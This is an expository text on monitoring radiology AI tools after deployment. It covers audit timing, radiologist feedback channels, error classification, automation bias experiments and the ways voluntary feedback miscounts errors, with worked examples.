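Brady and colleagues recommend re-evaluation at least once a year and whenever the manufacturer issues a new version. They want it more often where a failure would put patients at greater risk. The College likewise suggests regular review for acute findings such as pneumothorax and lighter checks for lower-risk uses, partly so that the audits don't take up the time the AI saves. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* points out that retrospective audits take a lot of resources, often depend on verified diagnoses, and may not detect a new problem promptly.

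A department can judge a tool's risk with four questions that Brady and colleagues propose asking before purchase: how often the tool makes errors, how likely staff are to notice an error, how likely they are to correct it if they notice, and what happens to the patient if they don't. A tool that measures nodule growth deserves more frequent audits than one that outlines the liver for a surgeon to check. The liver tool may make frequent errors that do little harm, because the surgeon sees and corrects them. The nodule tool may make fewer errors, but hardly anyone will notice them and they can delay a cancer diagnosis.

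The number of confirmed cases limits how often a hospital can usefully measure sensitivity. A hospital with 20 confirmed pneumothoraces a month needs ten months to collect the 200 required to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Monthly figures based on 20 cases each would fluctuate by chance and cause needless alarm. Such a hospital would do better to review false positives and disagreements every month or quarter, and to calculate sensitivity once a year from all the cases collected. Between full audits, the College suggests watching indirect measures such as the flag rate. Cook and colleagues describe a similar schedule at Mayo Clinic, with daily checks for technical failures, weekly checks of usage and image data, and a formal review of each algorithm every year.

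If a department audits only once a year and accuracy falls the week after an audit, nobody will measure the fall for almost twelve months. A known change, such as an upgrade to a scanner or the AI, should therefore trigger its own audit. The department can re-run its fixed test set after an AI upgrade, or review the first few hundred new examinations after a scanner upgrade, and compare the results with the baseline before it relies on the tool again.

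## Collecting structured feedback from radiologists

Radiologists notice the AI tool's errors between audits, but the department loses most of these observations unless it gives radiologists somewhere to record them. Structured feedback uses the same fields for every report, so the department can later count the reports, sort them by scanner or software version, and go back to the images. It can't do this with a remark in the corridor that the AI has been bad lately.

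### What departments do now

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not yet monitoring any tool, mostly because their projects were still in early validation. Much of what the radiologists described was therefore how they had first tested a tool and how they might continue. The most common method was a manual, retrospective comparison of AI results with radiology reports. Some departments also let radiologists flag cases through a PACS folder, a secure upload to the vendor or a form behind a QR code. Others used surveys, codes in the report or a log of edited measurements.

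Chow and colleagues interviewed only 16 radiologists. They had approached 36 with a known interest in AI, but 20 declined or did not reply. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the 16. Departments with less interest in AI probably do less monitoring, although some of the ten may have started monitoring since 2024. The study is more useful for the methods and objections it reports than for estimating how common each one is.

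### Eight feedback channels

The ratings below are rough because coverage, the share of AI-processed examinations that received feedback, depends heavily on how a department sets up a feedback channel.

| Channel | Effort for the radiologist | Likely coverage | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree/disagree button | One click per examination | High only if users click every time | Whether the radiologist disagreed, but not why |
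| Accept/rework/reject control | One click, often part of finishing the case | High if the result goes no further without a click | Whether the output was usable or correctable |
| Edited segmentation or measurement | None beyond the clinical correction | High if staff check every output | Size and position of the error |
| Structured code in the report | A few seconds | High if the department requires it | The radiologist's own finding, in countable form |
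| PACS folder | A few clicks | Low | The images, without a reason |
| QR-code form | A minute or more | Low | Error type, consequence and comments |
| IT ticket | Several minutes | Very low | Detailed description of a fault |
| Periodic survey | Several minutes, once or twice a year | None, since answers concern no particular examination | Trust, usefulness and general complaints |

In the Moscow mammography project, Vasilev and colleagues used feedback buttons to collect 8,406 responses from 33 users, who agreed with the AI in 79.2% of cases and disagreed in 20.8%. A department could track the disagreement rate from month to month, but it isn't the AI's error rate. A disagreement may concern anything from a missed cancer to a slightly misplaced outline, and the radiologist may be wrong.

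The radiologists in Chow and colleagues' study had other objections to buttons. One said that vendors sell AI as a way to reduce work, but clicking on every case adds work. Another had found that some colleagues feel motivated to click and others have no time. A third said of the button, "that's not monitoring, that's alert reporting", because users tend to click on errors and skip the normal cases. The resulting bias can be large when few cases receive feedback. In 2024, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) described an approach at Greensboro Radiology, a US practice, that partly addresses this problem. The practice uses small feedback windows supplied by the vendors and asks radiologists to record correct AI findings too, especially those they might have missed on their own.

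Radiologists have more reason to give feedback when doing so advances their own work. Cook and colleagues describe how radiologists at Mayo Clinic review the output of four in-house algorithms in a viewer called ROCKET. One of these algorithms measures the kidneys and liver in patients with polycystic disease. The radiologist checks the outlines on the scan and presses one of three buttons. "Accept" sends the result to the PACS, and the radiologist can then insert the volumes into the report. "Rework" sends the scan to imaging specialists, who correct the outline. "Reject" is for unusable results, typically because the scan is too noisy. Since a rejection may reflect a poor scan rather than a poor algorithm, the system needs to record the reason for it.

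Click counts can also mislead. Radiologists at Mayo Clinic can use a result without clicking anything. In one week, a body-composition algorithm received far more clicks than usual. The team traced them to a new user who wanted the kidney-stone results but had also clicked the wrong entries in the list, and it rewrote its training material.

When staff correct an AI outline, their changes show how far off it was. Mayo Clinic keeps the corrected outlines for three algorithms and compares them with the originals by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two sizes. For example, a 100 ml AI outline of a kidney and a 110 ml corrected outline that share 95 ml have a coefficient of 2 × 95 / (100 + 110), or 0.90. Identical outlines score 1. At the annual review, the team checks whether the coefficient varies with scanner settings.

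A radiologist who leaves an outline unedited may have checked it or ignored it. Displaying the outline clearly helps, because it is easier to see that an outline spills into a neighbouring blood vessel than to spot a wrong volume from the number alone. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a system that sends the PACS a CT image with the liver and spleen outlines overlaid, so that the radiologist can check them before using the measurements.

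A structured code records what the radiologist found rather than what they think of the AI. In one evaluation that Chow and colleagues describe, radiologists added a set code to their chest radiograph reports, which made it easier to compare the reports with the AI results. If the department requires the code in every report, feedback doesn't depend on radiologists remembering to report problems.

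A PACS folder keeps interesting cases together, but six months later people may not remember why a case was added. A QR-code form records the reason. But if the form opens on a phone that isn't linked to the PACS, the radiologist has to type in the examination number, and one wrong digit can make the report useless.

IT tickets are best for reporting results that never arrive. At Mayo Clinic, specialists who prepare 3D images of the brain and neck arteries filed tickets when an algorithm failed to return an outline. They had good reason to, because a case took a median of 44 minutes without the outline and 19 minutes with it. The tickets looked like separate problems until the 2024 annual review, when the team analysed the failures together and found that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners, specifically from very large images and very thin slices. The team stopped sending such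 images to the algorithm and developed a new model. If every ticket had included the scanner model and slice thickness, someone might have seen the pattern sooner.

A survey can show that a tool is unpopular, but seldom whether the tool has changed. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports that only 12 of 65 radiologists (18.5%) agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. If the survey were repeated a year later and 21 of 65 agreed, the share would have risen by 14 percentage points, but with the two surveys treated as separate samples, the 95% interval would run from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 29. Surveys are better at finding problems that no error form covers. Mayo Clinic asks each algorithm's users for comments before its annual review. In 2024, users of a tool that aligns PET scans with CT or MRI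 said that it saved a lot of time and asked for it to work with more radiotracers, the injected substances that PET detects. The team made that request a priority, although the comments were unrelated to drift.

Most departments would benefit from one quick control on every case, a short form that opens only when the radiologist disagrees, and a ticket for missing results. A hospital with several AI tools should use the same control for all of them. AuntMinnieEurope's *12 key points to remember for AI deployment* reports similar advice from an expert group, which prefers one monitoring interface for a whole AI platform to a separate system in each vendor's viewer.

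### The PACS rejection pilot

At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, the consultant Sergey Morozov described a pilot project by Peter Mildenberger that aims to build a feedback step into the PACS, so that radiologists can reject an AI result when it is really wrong (Carey, 2026, in *ECR*). In the same session, the radiologist Hugh Harvey said that busy radiologists won't search the documentation for an email address to report a single case. The pilot's feedback step would remove that obstacle. One of Chow and colleagues' interviewees said that the vendor had neither suggested how to monitor its tool nor set up any way to send feedback.

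If radiologists reject only what is "really wrong", they click less often, but the department learns little about small measurement errors. Each radiologist also decides what "really" means, and people differ a great deal in this. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, a proof-of-concept study, three radiologists accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of the report suggestions from the same AI system. If the first and third shared a department's work equally, the rejection rate would be about 45%. If the third then did four-fifths of the work, the rate would rise to 54% with no change in the software.

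Harvey proposed that if every radiologist consistently disagrees with the AI, the department has an AI problem, but if only one does, the problem may be with that radiologist. Consistent disagreement from everyone is a reasonable prompt to investigate, though everyone may also complain after a fall in prevalence, as in the surgical ward example. Attributing the problem to a lone dissenter is riskier, because that radiologist may be the only one checking the AI carefully or the only one reading from a new scanner. Some people at the session worried that others could use their recorded disagreements against them, and careless use of Harvey's rule would do that.

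Morozov insisted that somebody has to check what radiologists have rejected. To do that, the reviewer needs more than the fact of a click.

### A minimum record

The invented record below concerns a false pneumothorax flag on a radiograph from Room 2, three days after an upgrade to the X-ray machine's image-processing software.

| Field | Invented entry | Drift question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
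| Examination identifier | CXR-20418 | When did the errors begin, and in which patients? |
| AI software version | 3.2, in use since 1 June | Did the errors begin with a new AI version? |
| Scanner software version | Room 2, version 7.1, in use since 14 September | Do the errors come from one machine or follow an upgrade? |
| AI output | Pneumothorax at top of right lung; score 0.71, threshold 0.60 | Do the wrong scores lie just above the threshold or far above it? |
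| Radiologist's finding | No pneumothorax; skin fold | Does the same look-alike keep causing errors? |
| Error type | False alarm | Which measure may have fallen, sensitivity or specificity? |
| AI seen before reading | Yes | Could the AI have influenced the radiologist and hidden some misses? |
| Clinical consequence | Repeat radiograph, no treatment | Is the problem harmful enough to act on before the next audit? |
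| Confidence | 4 out of 5 | Are radiologists flagging clear errors or borderline cases? |
| Adjudicated result | False alarm, confirmed by a second radiologist on 21 September | Do more flags mean more real errors? |

One record can't show drift. If the department receives 12 such records in a fortnight and 10 of them come from Room 2, the upgrade may be the cause. But the department also has to know how many radiographs each room produced. If Room 2 produces 80% of them, about 10 of the 12 records would be expected to come from there even if the upgrade had no effect.

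Ten fields are too many for a radiologist to fill in by hand. Software can copy the identifier, the versions and the AI output, and often the finding from the report. The radiologist enters the error type, their confidence and whether they saw the AI output first. The reviewer adds the adjudicated result and can complete the clinical consequence, which the radiologist may not know at the time. A short form also fits the Royal College of Radiologists' draft guideline, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, which says AI must not add to radiologists' burden.

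It can be hard to record whether the radiologist saw the AI result before reading. Under the draft, AI results should be in the PACS before a person starts to interpret the images, so in many departments the result will be available from the start, whether or not the radiologist looks at it. The draft's preferred option for trainees is marks that the viewer can hide during the first reading and show afterwards. If the PACS logged when someone switched the marks on, it could fill in this field automatically. The field also needs an option for results that came too late. DI Europe's *AI after deployment* (2026), another account of the congress session, reports Morozov's warning that some AI results arrive only after the radiologist has finalised the report.

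The adjudicated result matters because when the AI and the radiologist disagree, the radiologist is often wrong. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* compared AI with readers of varying experience in Singapore. In 49% of the disagreements with consultants, the AI was correct and the consultant had missed a cancer, and the figure for junior residents was 60%. These shares depend on how many of the mammograms show cancer, so they don't carry over to routine screening. Still, a department that counted every disagreement in that study as an AI error would have been wrong more than half the time.

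### A standard format for feedback

Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), a body that writes specifications for exchanging data between medical systems, has published a standard format for part of this record. Kämmerer (2025) traces the idea to a 2024 test event in Trieste, where participants connecting AI to reporting software identified the need for a standard way to pass on assessed AI findings. The result, IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), is still in trial use. It gives each AI finding one of six labels:

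- accepted: the assessor considers it correct
- modified: the assessor corrected it
- rejected: the assessor considers it wrong
- added: the AI missed it and the assessor put it in
- unable to assess: it remains unclear after review
- unassessed: nobody has judged it.

The format also has fields for the AI software version, the assessor, the time and the basis of the judgement, which can be a review by one person or several, or an automatic comparison with the report. It has no field for the severity of a rejected finding, so a department has to record the clinical consequence separately. It also can't separate findings that the AI delivers as a single flat picture. If such a picture shows three nodules and one is wrong, the radiologist must accept or reject all three. A department should therefore ask vendors for structured output.

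During ordinary reporting, radiologists label only the findings they put in the report. IHE notes that these labels are of limited use for performance statistics, because an unlabelled finding may also be correct. Statistics require the assessor to document every error and to count each remaining finding as accepted or as impossible to assess. This works in a planned review, where somebody looks at every finding, but in routine use it would treat findings as accepted just because the radiologist hadn't commented on them.

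IHE proposes two alarm measures. The "prevalence of correct results" is accepted findings divided by accepted plus modified findings. The "prevalence of incorrect results" is the sum of rejected, modified and added findings, divided by the same denominator. Because that denominator excludes rejected findings, the first measure does not change when rejections rise, and the second can exceed 100%. Suppose that in one month radiologists accept 60 findings, modify 10, reject 25 and add 5. The first measure is 60 / 70, or 86%, and the second is 40 / 70, or 57%. If rejections triple to 75, the first measure is still 86% and the second reaches 129%. A simpler measure is the share of assessed AI findings that radiologists rejected, which rises from 25 / 95 (26%) to 75 / 145 (52%).

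### Classifying errors

A label such as "rejected" covers several different faults, which the classification below separates. The reviewer works down the list and stops at the first type that fits.

| Error type | Rule | Example | What an increase may indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing output | The AI should have returned a result and did not | No result for an eligible chest radiograph | A fault in image selection, transfer or processing |
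| Unsuitable input | The image was outside the tool's intended use or too poor to analyse | A child's head CT sent to an adult tool | A change in patients, scan quality or routing |
| Missed finding | The finding is present and the AI did not report it | A small pneumothorax with no flag | Lower sensitivity |
| False alarm | The AI reported a finding that is absent | A skin fold marked as pneumothorax | Lower specificity, or rarer disease if the share of flags that are false has risen |
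| Wrong location | The AI reported a real finding but marked the wrong place | Air beside the right lung, mark on the left | Poorer localisation, or images in the wrong orientation |
| Wrong measurement | The value differs from a trusted one by more than a set margin | A nodule volume 20% too large when the margin is 15% | A change in slice thickness, image processing or the AI |
| Usability complaint | The output is correct but late, unclear or awkward to use | A correct flag that arrives after the report | A slower network or a changed display |

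The order matters. If a tool for adults misses a bleed on a child's scan and the reviewer files it under missed findings, the tool will seem less sensitive in adults. Someone may then look for a fault in the algorithm, when the actual error was including the child's scan in the tool's reading list.

The audit protocol needs a separate rule for findings marked in the wrong location. If the AI flags a pneumothorax on the wrong side, an auditor who counts examinations would record a true positive, because the patient has a pneumothorax and the AI flagged the radiograph, while an auditor who counts individual marks would record one miss and one false alarm. Either method is defensible, but switching between them will make accuracy appear to change when it has not. If an examination contains two separate errors, each should have its own record.

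The error type also doesn't show how much harm an error caused, since a false alarm may waste ten seconds or lead a doctor to put a drain into a healthy chest. One of Chow and colleagues' interviewees complained that nobody has defined an "AI adverse event", which makes it hard to know what to report to the vendor. Until a definition exists, the department can at least record in plain words what happened to the patient.

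### Reviewing the flags and replying

The Royal College of Radiologists wants each department to name one person who is responsible for post-deployment monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director. In Chow and colleagues' study, some departments had local AI leads with time set aside in their job plans to review every flagged case. The leads explained to users why the AI made mistakes and passed the cases on to the vendor. AI leads need a medical physicist for changes in image quality, a radiologist who wasn't involved in the original report for disputed findings, and usually IT staff for missing results.

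A department can sort radiologists' flags by severity, as Mayo Clinic's ticket system does with faults. The deadlines below are a reasonable starting point for a hospital that has none.

| Flag | Who reviews it | How quickly | What the reporter hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm, or a report that may need correcting | Duty radiologist, then the AI lead | Same day | A call or message with the decision |
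| Missing output | IT staff | Next working day | The cause, and when the fault is fixed |
| Other suspected AI error | Independent radiologist | Within two weeks | The adjudicated result |
| Usability complaint | AI lead | Monthly | What will change, or why nothing will |

Checking radiologists' flags takes staff time. In the earlier example, the AI and the reports disagreed on 59 of 1,000 radiographs. If radiologists flag half of these and each flag takes three minutes to check, one tool will require about 90 minutes of review per 1,000 radiographs. One interviewee in Chow and colleagues' study monitored AI without pay or recognised time, which is unlikely to continue when clinical workloads rise.

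Radiologists who report problems also need to hear what happened next. At Mayo Clinic, whoever submitted a ticket receives a notice when the team has resolved the problem. One radiologist interviewed by Chow and colleagues had found that people report more when they learn what happened to their earlier reports, that otherwise "it just fades off", and that telling them once or twice is not enough. This is one person's experience and not a measured effect, but replying takes little effort. In a position statement, the Royal College of Radiologists calls for a single national monitoring system with a simple way to flag errors and a fast feedback loop.

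A useful reply is specific. The department could tell the radiologist who reported the skin fold that a colleague confirmed the false alarm, that nine similar cases came from Room 2, and that a physicist is now checking the new processing software. If the adjudicator decides that the AI was right, the radiologist should hear that privately and may have to correct the report. The department should promise in writing not to use flags to rank or appraise its radiologists, or they will learn not to submit them.

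Patterns of error should be discussed more widely. The College suggests discussing AI errors in radiology events and learning meetings, where departments already review mistakes without blame. The AI lead should record the dates of these meetings alongside the feedback data, because a talk about skin folds, for example, will probably prompt more reports of them the following week, even if the AI is making no more errors than before.

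## Why voluntary feedback miscounts errors

An error flag is a radiologist's report that the AI got a case wrong. The number of error flags a department receives depends on the radiologists as well as the AI, because somebody has to notice each error and then take the trouble to report it. In any one month:

error flags = examinations × AI error rate × chance of noticing an error × chance of reporting a noticed error

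Suppose a hospital runs an AI tool on 2,000 examinations a month, and compare two months a year apart.

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 5% | 10% |
| AI errors | 100 | 200 |
| Share of errors that radiologists notice | 60% | 50% |
| Errors noticed | 60 | 100 |
| Share of noticed errors that they report | 20% | 10% |
| Error flags | 12 | 10 |

In this example, the AI makes twice as many errors, yet the department receives fewer flags because radiologists have become slightly less watchful and half as willing to fill in a form. The error rates are invented but plausible. Carey reports an estimate by Hugh Harvey that radiologists who use AI may see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports. The estimate is one speaker's impression, and a discrepancy isn't always the AI's fault.

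The count also varies by chance. Even if nothing changes, a hospital that averages 12 flags a month will receive between 6 and 19 in about 19 months out of 20.

The formula also leaves out flags on cases where the AI was right. In the Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, the AI was right in most of the disagreements. Brady and colleagues describe algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in which people reject information because it comes from a machine. If a department loses faith in the tool after hearing about one embarrassing AI mistake, flags may rise while accuracy stays the same. The count should therefore include only flags that a reviewer has confirmed.

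### Errors that nobody notices

A radiologist can't report an AI miss that they have also missed. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites a study in which radiology reports identified 72.3% of abnormal chest radiographs. At that rate, radiologists would overlook about 28% of the abnormal radiographs that the AI missed if their misses were unrelated to the AI's. The real share is probably higher, because some findings, such as a faint nodule behind a rib, are hard for both to detect.

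False alarms are easier to see than misses, so radiologists may flag fewer errors even as the AI misses more cases. In the earlier table of 1,000 radiographs, the AI raised 45 false alarms and missed 10 pneumothoraces. If a scanner upgrade lowered the AI's scores, it might instead raise 20 false alarms and miss 25 pneumothoraces. If radiologists notice 90% of false alarms and 40% of misses, and report a fifth of what they notice, the number of flags would fall from about 9 to about 6. The department would think the tool had improved, although it missed 15 more pneumothoraces.

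### Automation bias in reader experiments

Radiologists who see the AI result are less likely to notice some of its errors. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They assessed 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In 14 of the cases, the AI had missed a cancer. The median reader found 71% of those cancers (about 10) alone but only 39% (5 or 6) with the AI. Eye tracking showed that readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on these images with the AI (0.44) than without it (0.47).

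The same readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it on 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked. One of these cases appears in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The AI placed three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when they read it alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. The AI round always came second, so practice may also have helped.

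Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, used a sham AI to control its mistakes. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs on four occasions and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. The sham AI called four cancers normal and eight normal radiographs abnormal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of those four cancers without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the results. They missed fewest when the AI drew a box around suspicious areas on the images it called abnormal, perhaps because the boxes left them more attention for the rest. Each percentage is based on only five radiologists reading four cancers, because the researchers excluded data from one who realized the AI was a sham.

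In an experiment on brain aneurysms (bulges in the arteries), false AI marks swayed the least experienced radiologists more than the most experienced. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gave nine radiologists 20 scans, half of which carried at least one false AI mark, and told them to look at the AI marks first. The three least experienced readers became much less willing to call the marked spots clear, and recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for them instead of 9. The three most experienced did not change their ratings overall. However, many readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about missed aneurysms. The experiment tested only false alarms, so it can't show whether the experienced readers would have caught aneurysms the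 software missed.

In two other experiments, all the readers had AI advice, and the researchers compared cases with right and wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to put mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. The supposed AI was right on the first 10 mammograms, which built trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a 2024 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a larger experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest radiographs. They looked at every image before they saw the advice, yet when the advice was wrong, only about a quarter of their diagnoses were right. Forming an opinion first may therefore protect readers less than one would hope, at least when they don't have to write it down.

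| Experiment | AI error | Compared with | Correct in comparison | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | Missed cancer | Same cases, no AI | 71% | 39% |
| Taib and colleagues | False mark | Same cases, no AI | 21% | 39% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Missed cancer | Same cases, no AI | 97% | 67–79% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | False alarm | Same cases, no AI | 49% | 14–20% |
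| Kim and colleagues, least experienced | False mark | Same cases, no AI | 63% | 23% |
| Kim and colleagues, most experienced | False mark | Same cases, no AI | 63% | 63% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | Wrong category | Cases with right advice | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced | Wrong category | Cases with right advice | 82% | 46% |
| RSNA | Wrong diagnosis | Cases with right advice | 85–93% | 24–26% |

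(For Kim and colleagues, "correct" means that the reader rated the spot as certainly free of an aneurysm.)

These percentages can't go straight into the formula. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the system in the Dratsch experiment was simulated and that its figures don't apply directly to practice. The simulated AI was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a much higher error rate than most departments would accept. Readers have less reason to be suspicious of a better tool but more reason to be careful with real patients, and it's hard to say which matters more.

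Readers also do not always defer to the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion on a mammogram was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. AI support can also improve readers' average performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers were better at distinguishing mammograms with cancer from those without it when they had the AI. But readers can improve on average and still do worse on the few cases where the AI is wrong, which are the only cases that can produce error flags.

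The evidence is mixed on whether a department can rely on its senior radiologists to notice AI errors. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of abnormality on chest radiographs. Wrong AI predictions made the radiologists less accurate, but years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit from the AI and who would do worse with it.

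Asking radiologists whether they trust the AI too much won't settle whether they do. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. They may be right about themselves, but Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that automation bias, unlike fatigue, is "invisible from the inside".

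For drift, it matters most whether the chance of noticing an error changes over the months. *MDEF-AI* proposes the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe, and argues that this tendency grows as clinicians come to trust a system. If so, a tool that had worked well for two years would get the least scrutiny just before its accuracy fell. This is a theory, however, and the experiments above lasted only a few sessions. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, two radiologists call for studies of how people's use of AI changes during real deployment.

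### Errors that radiologists notice but do not report

Chow and colleagues heard in their interviews that the extra work of reporting makes it hard to get users to record errors consistently. Workload can also rise at the same time as the error rate. During a winter surge, a hospital takes more portable radiographs of very ill patients, which the AI may misread more often, and radiologists have less time to fill in forms. The department may then receive the fewest reports in the months when errors are most common.

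Feedback may also fade as a tool's novelty wears off, though there is little firm evidence of how quickly this happens. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial indication from the Montreal Heart Institute. A fifth of the 25 users there were no longer active, although the number of procedures in which clinicians consulted an AI result rose from about 50 to about 110 a month over six months. Use of a tool can evidently grow while the group of people who might comment on it shrinks.

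Radiologists also get used to recurring faults. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, a report of the LungIMPACT trial, mentions that readers said they quickly dismissed most false AI findings. Someone who has dismissed the same overlapping rib shadow fifty times has little reason to report it again. A fault can therefore disappear from the feedback while still occurring every day, and the department may conclude that the manufacturer has fixed it. Quick dismissal also has a clinical risk. Some patients in the trial were diagnosed with lung cancer after a reader had dismissed a positive AI finding, although the researchers knew of only a few definite reader errors.

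Fear of liability is a plausible cause of miscounted errors, but the evidence for it is indirect. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in one session that the AI results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. On the eight normal radiographs that the AI called abnormal, the radiologists wrongly asked for a CT scan in 86.0% of readings when told the results would be kept and in 80.5% when told they would be deleted. The researchers think radiologists feel safer agreeing with a recorded AI result. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

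Patients' reactions may give radiologists a reason to avoid contradicting the AI. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, an online randomised experiment, 47.9% of participants would have followed the advice of a radiologist who saw less cause for concern than the AI did, compared with 63% to 65% in the other groups. None of these studies counted error flags, but a flag puts a disagreement in writing, so a radiologist who prefers not to contradict a recorded AI result will probably not want to file one.

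### The ratings at the Montreal Heart Institute

A high approval rate can mean little when most results go unrated, as happened in the Montreal project. The project's open-source platform, PACS-AI, runs imaging AI inside a hospital and lets users rate each result. Over 13 weeks to August 2026, users at the Institute gave 638 ratings, of which 498 (78.1%) were positive. The ratings covered 14.9% of the AI's reports, so about 3,640 of roughly 4,280 reports went unrated.

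The overall approval rate depends on what users would have thought of those:

overall approval = coverage × approval of rated reports + (1 − coverage) × approval of unrated reports

If users would have rejected every unrated report, overall approval would be 498 / 4,280, or about 12%. If they would have approved every one, it would be about 97%. The ratings alone can't narrow this range, but an assumption about the unrated reports can. For example, assuming that between 60% and 90% of them were acceptable gives an overall figure of 63% to 88%. Without such an assumption, the width of the range equals the share of reports that nobody rated, so at least 90% of reports must be rated to narrow the range to ten points or less.

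Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Kadoury and colleagues write that clinicians review flagged and discordant cases more often than others, which would make the approval rate too low, but automation bias would make it too high.

The raters were probably not radiologists reading ordinary scans. The Institute is a heart hospital, and its 25 users are physicians and fellows whose specialties the paper does not give. The three models it runs on every angiogram analyse X-ray films of the heart's arteries, but the ratings cover all image types and every model on the platform, including some not in clinical use. The three angiogram models completed 515 analyses in the 47 days to 22 July. At that pace they would produce about 1,000 in 13 weeks, less than a quarter of the reports, so most of the reports seem to have come from other models. Without a breakdown by model, the 78.1% doesn't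 describe the performance of any one of them.

Approval also improved from week to week. The software may have improved, or the most critical users may have stopped rating. Suppose two users each rate 100 reports a month, and one rejects 20 and the other 40. Approval is 70%. If the stricter user gets tired of rating and rates only 20 reports the next month, rejecting 8, approval rises to 77%. PACS-AI prompts a re-examination when approval falls below a set threshold, so it would not prompt one in this case.

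The reasons for the 140 negative ratings are more useful than their number.

| Reason | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Missed a clinically relevant finding | 41 |
| Disagreement about a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong image series or wrong side of the body | 19 |
| Result too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

At least 38 of the 140 complaints, those about text and speed, are unrelated to accuracy. Counting all 140 as AI errors would overstate the error rate among the rated reports, regardless of the error rate among the unrated ones.

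### Correcting for missing feedback

The most reliable way to prevent missing ratings is for the software to pick a random sample of examinations and require a rating for each before the radiologist moves on to the next case. It should pick them after the radiologist has signed the report, because radiologists who know that a case is in the sample will read it more carefully than usual. Almost 100% of the sampled cases are then rated, and the assumption that rated cases resemble unrated ones holds because the sample is random.

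Required ratings still miss errors that the radiologist hasn't noticed. In the example of 2,000 examinations a month, radiologists would record errors in 3% of the sample in the first month (60% of 5%) and in 5% a year later (50% of 10%). The recorded error rate now moves in the right direction, but it rises by only two-thirds while the true rate doubles. Detecting a rise from 3% to 5% takes about 1,500 ratings in each period, by the sample-size formula for two audits. If radiologists noticed every error, 430 would be enough. A hospital that samples 5% of its examinations would collect 100 ratings a month and need 15 months for each period. Some radiologists will also click "agree" without looking if that is the quickest way to the next case.

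A project with enough staff can review nearly all the cases on which the AI and the reader disagree. The LungIMPACT team reviewed 26,505 such radiographs, 94% of the disagreements. But LungIMPACT was a funded trial, and its reviewers did not see cases where the AI and the reader agreed.

A department can easily track coverage by reader, recording how many AI results each radiologist saw and how many they rated. It can then tell when a change in approval comes from one person rating less, as in the example of the two users. It still can't tell whether the cases a person rated resemble the ones they skipped, because a radiologist who rates 40% of cases may have picked them at random or picked the worst. As with the flags themselves, the department should not use these figures to rank its radiologists.

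Weighting is meant to correct for uneven coverage after the ratings are collected. Each rating counts in proportion to the number of examinations it represents. Suppose a tool processes 1,000 examinations by day and 1,000 by night. Radiologists rate 300 of the daytime results and disagree with 30 (10%), and rate 50 of the night results and disagree with 15 (30%). The raw disagreement rate is 45 / 350, or 13%. Weighting counts day and night equally because they have the same number of examinations, which raises the rate to 20%.

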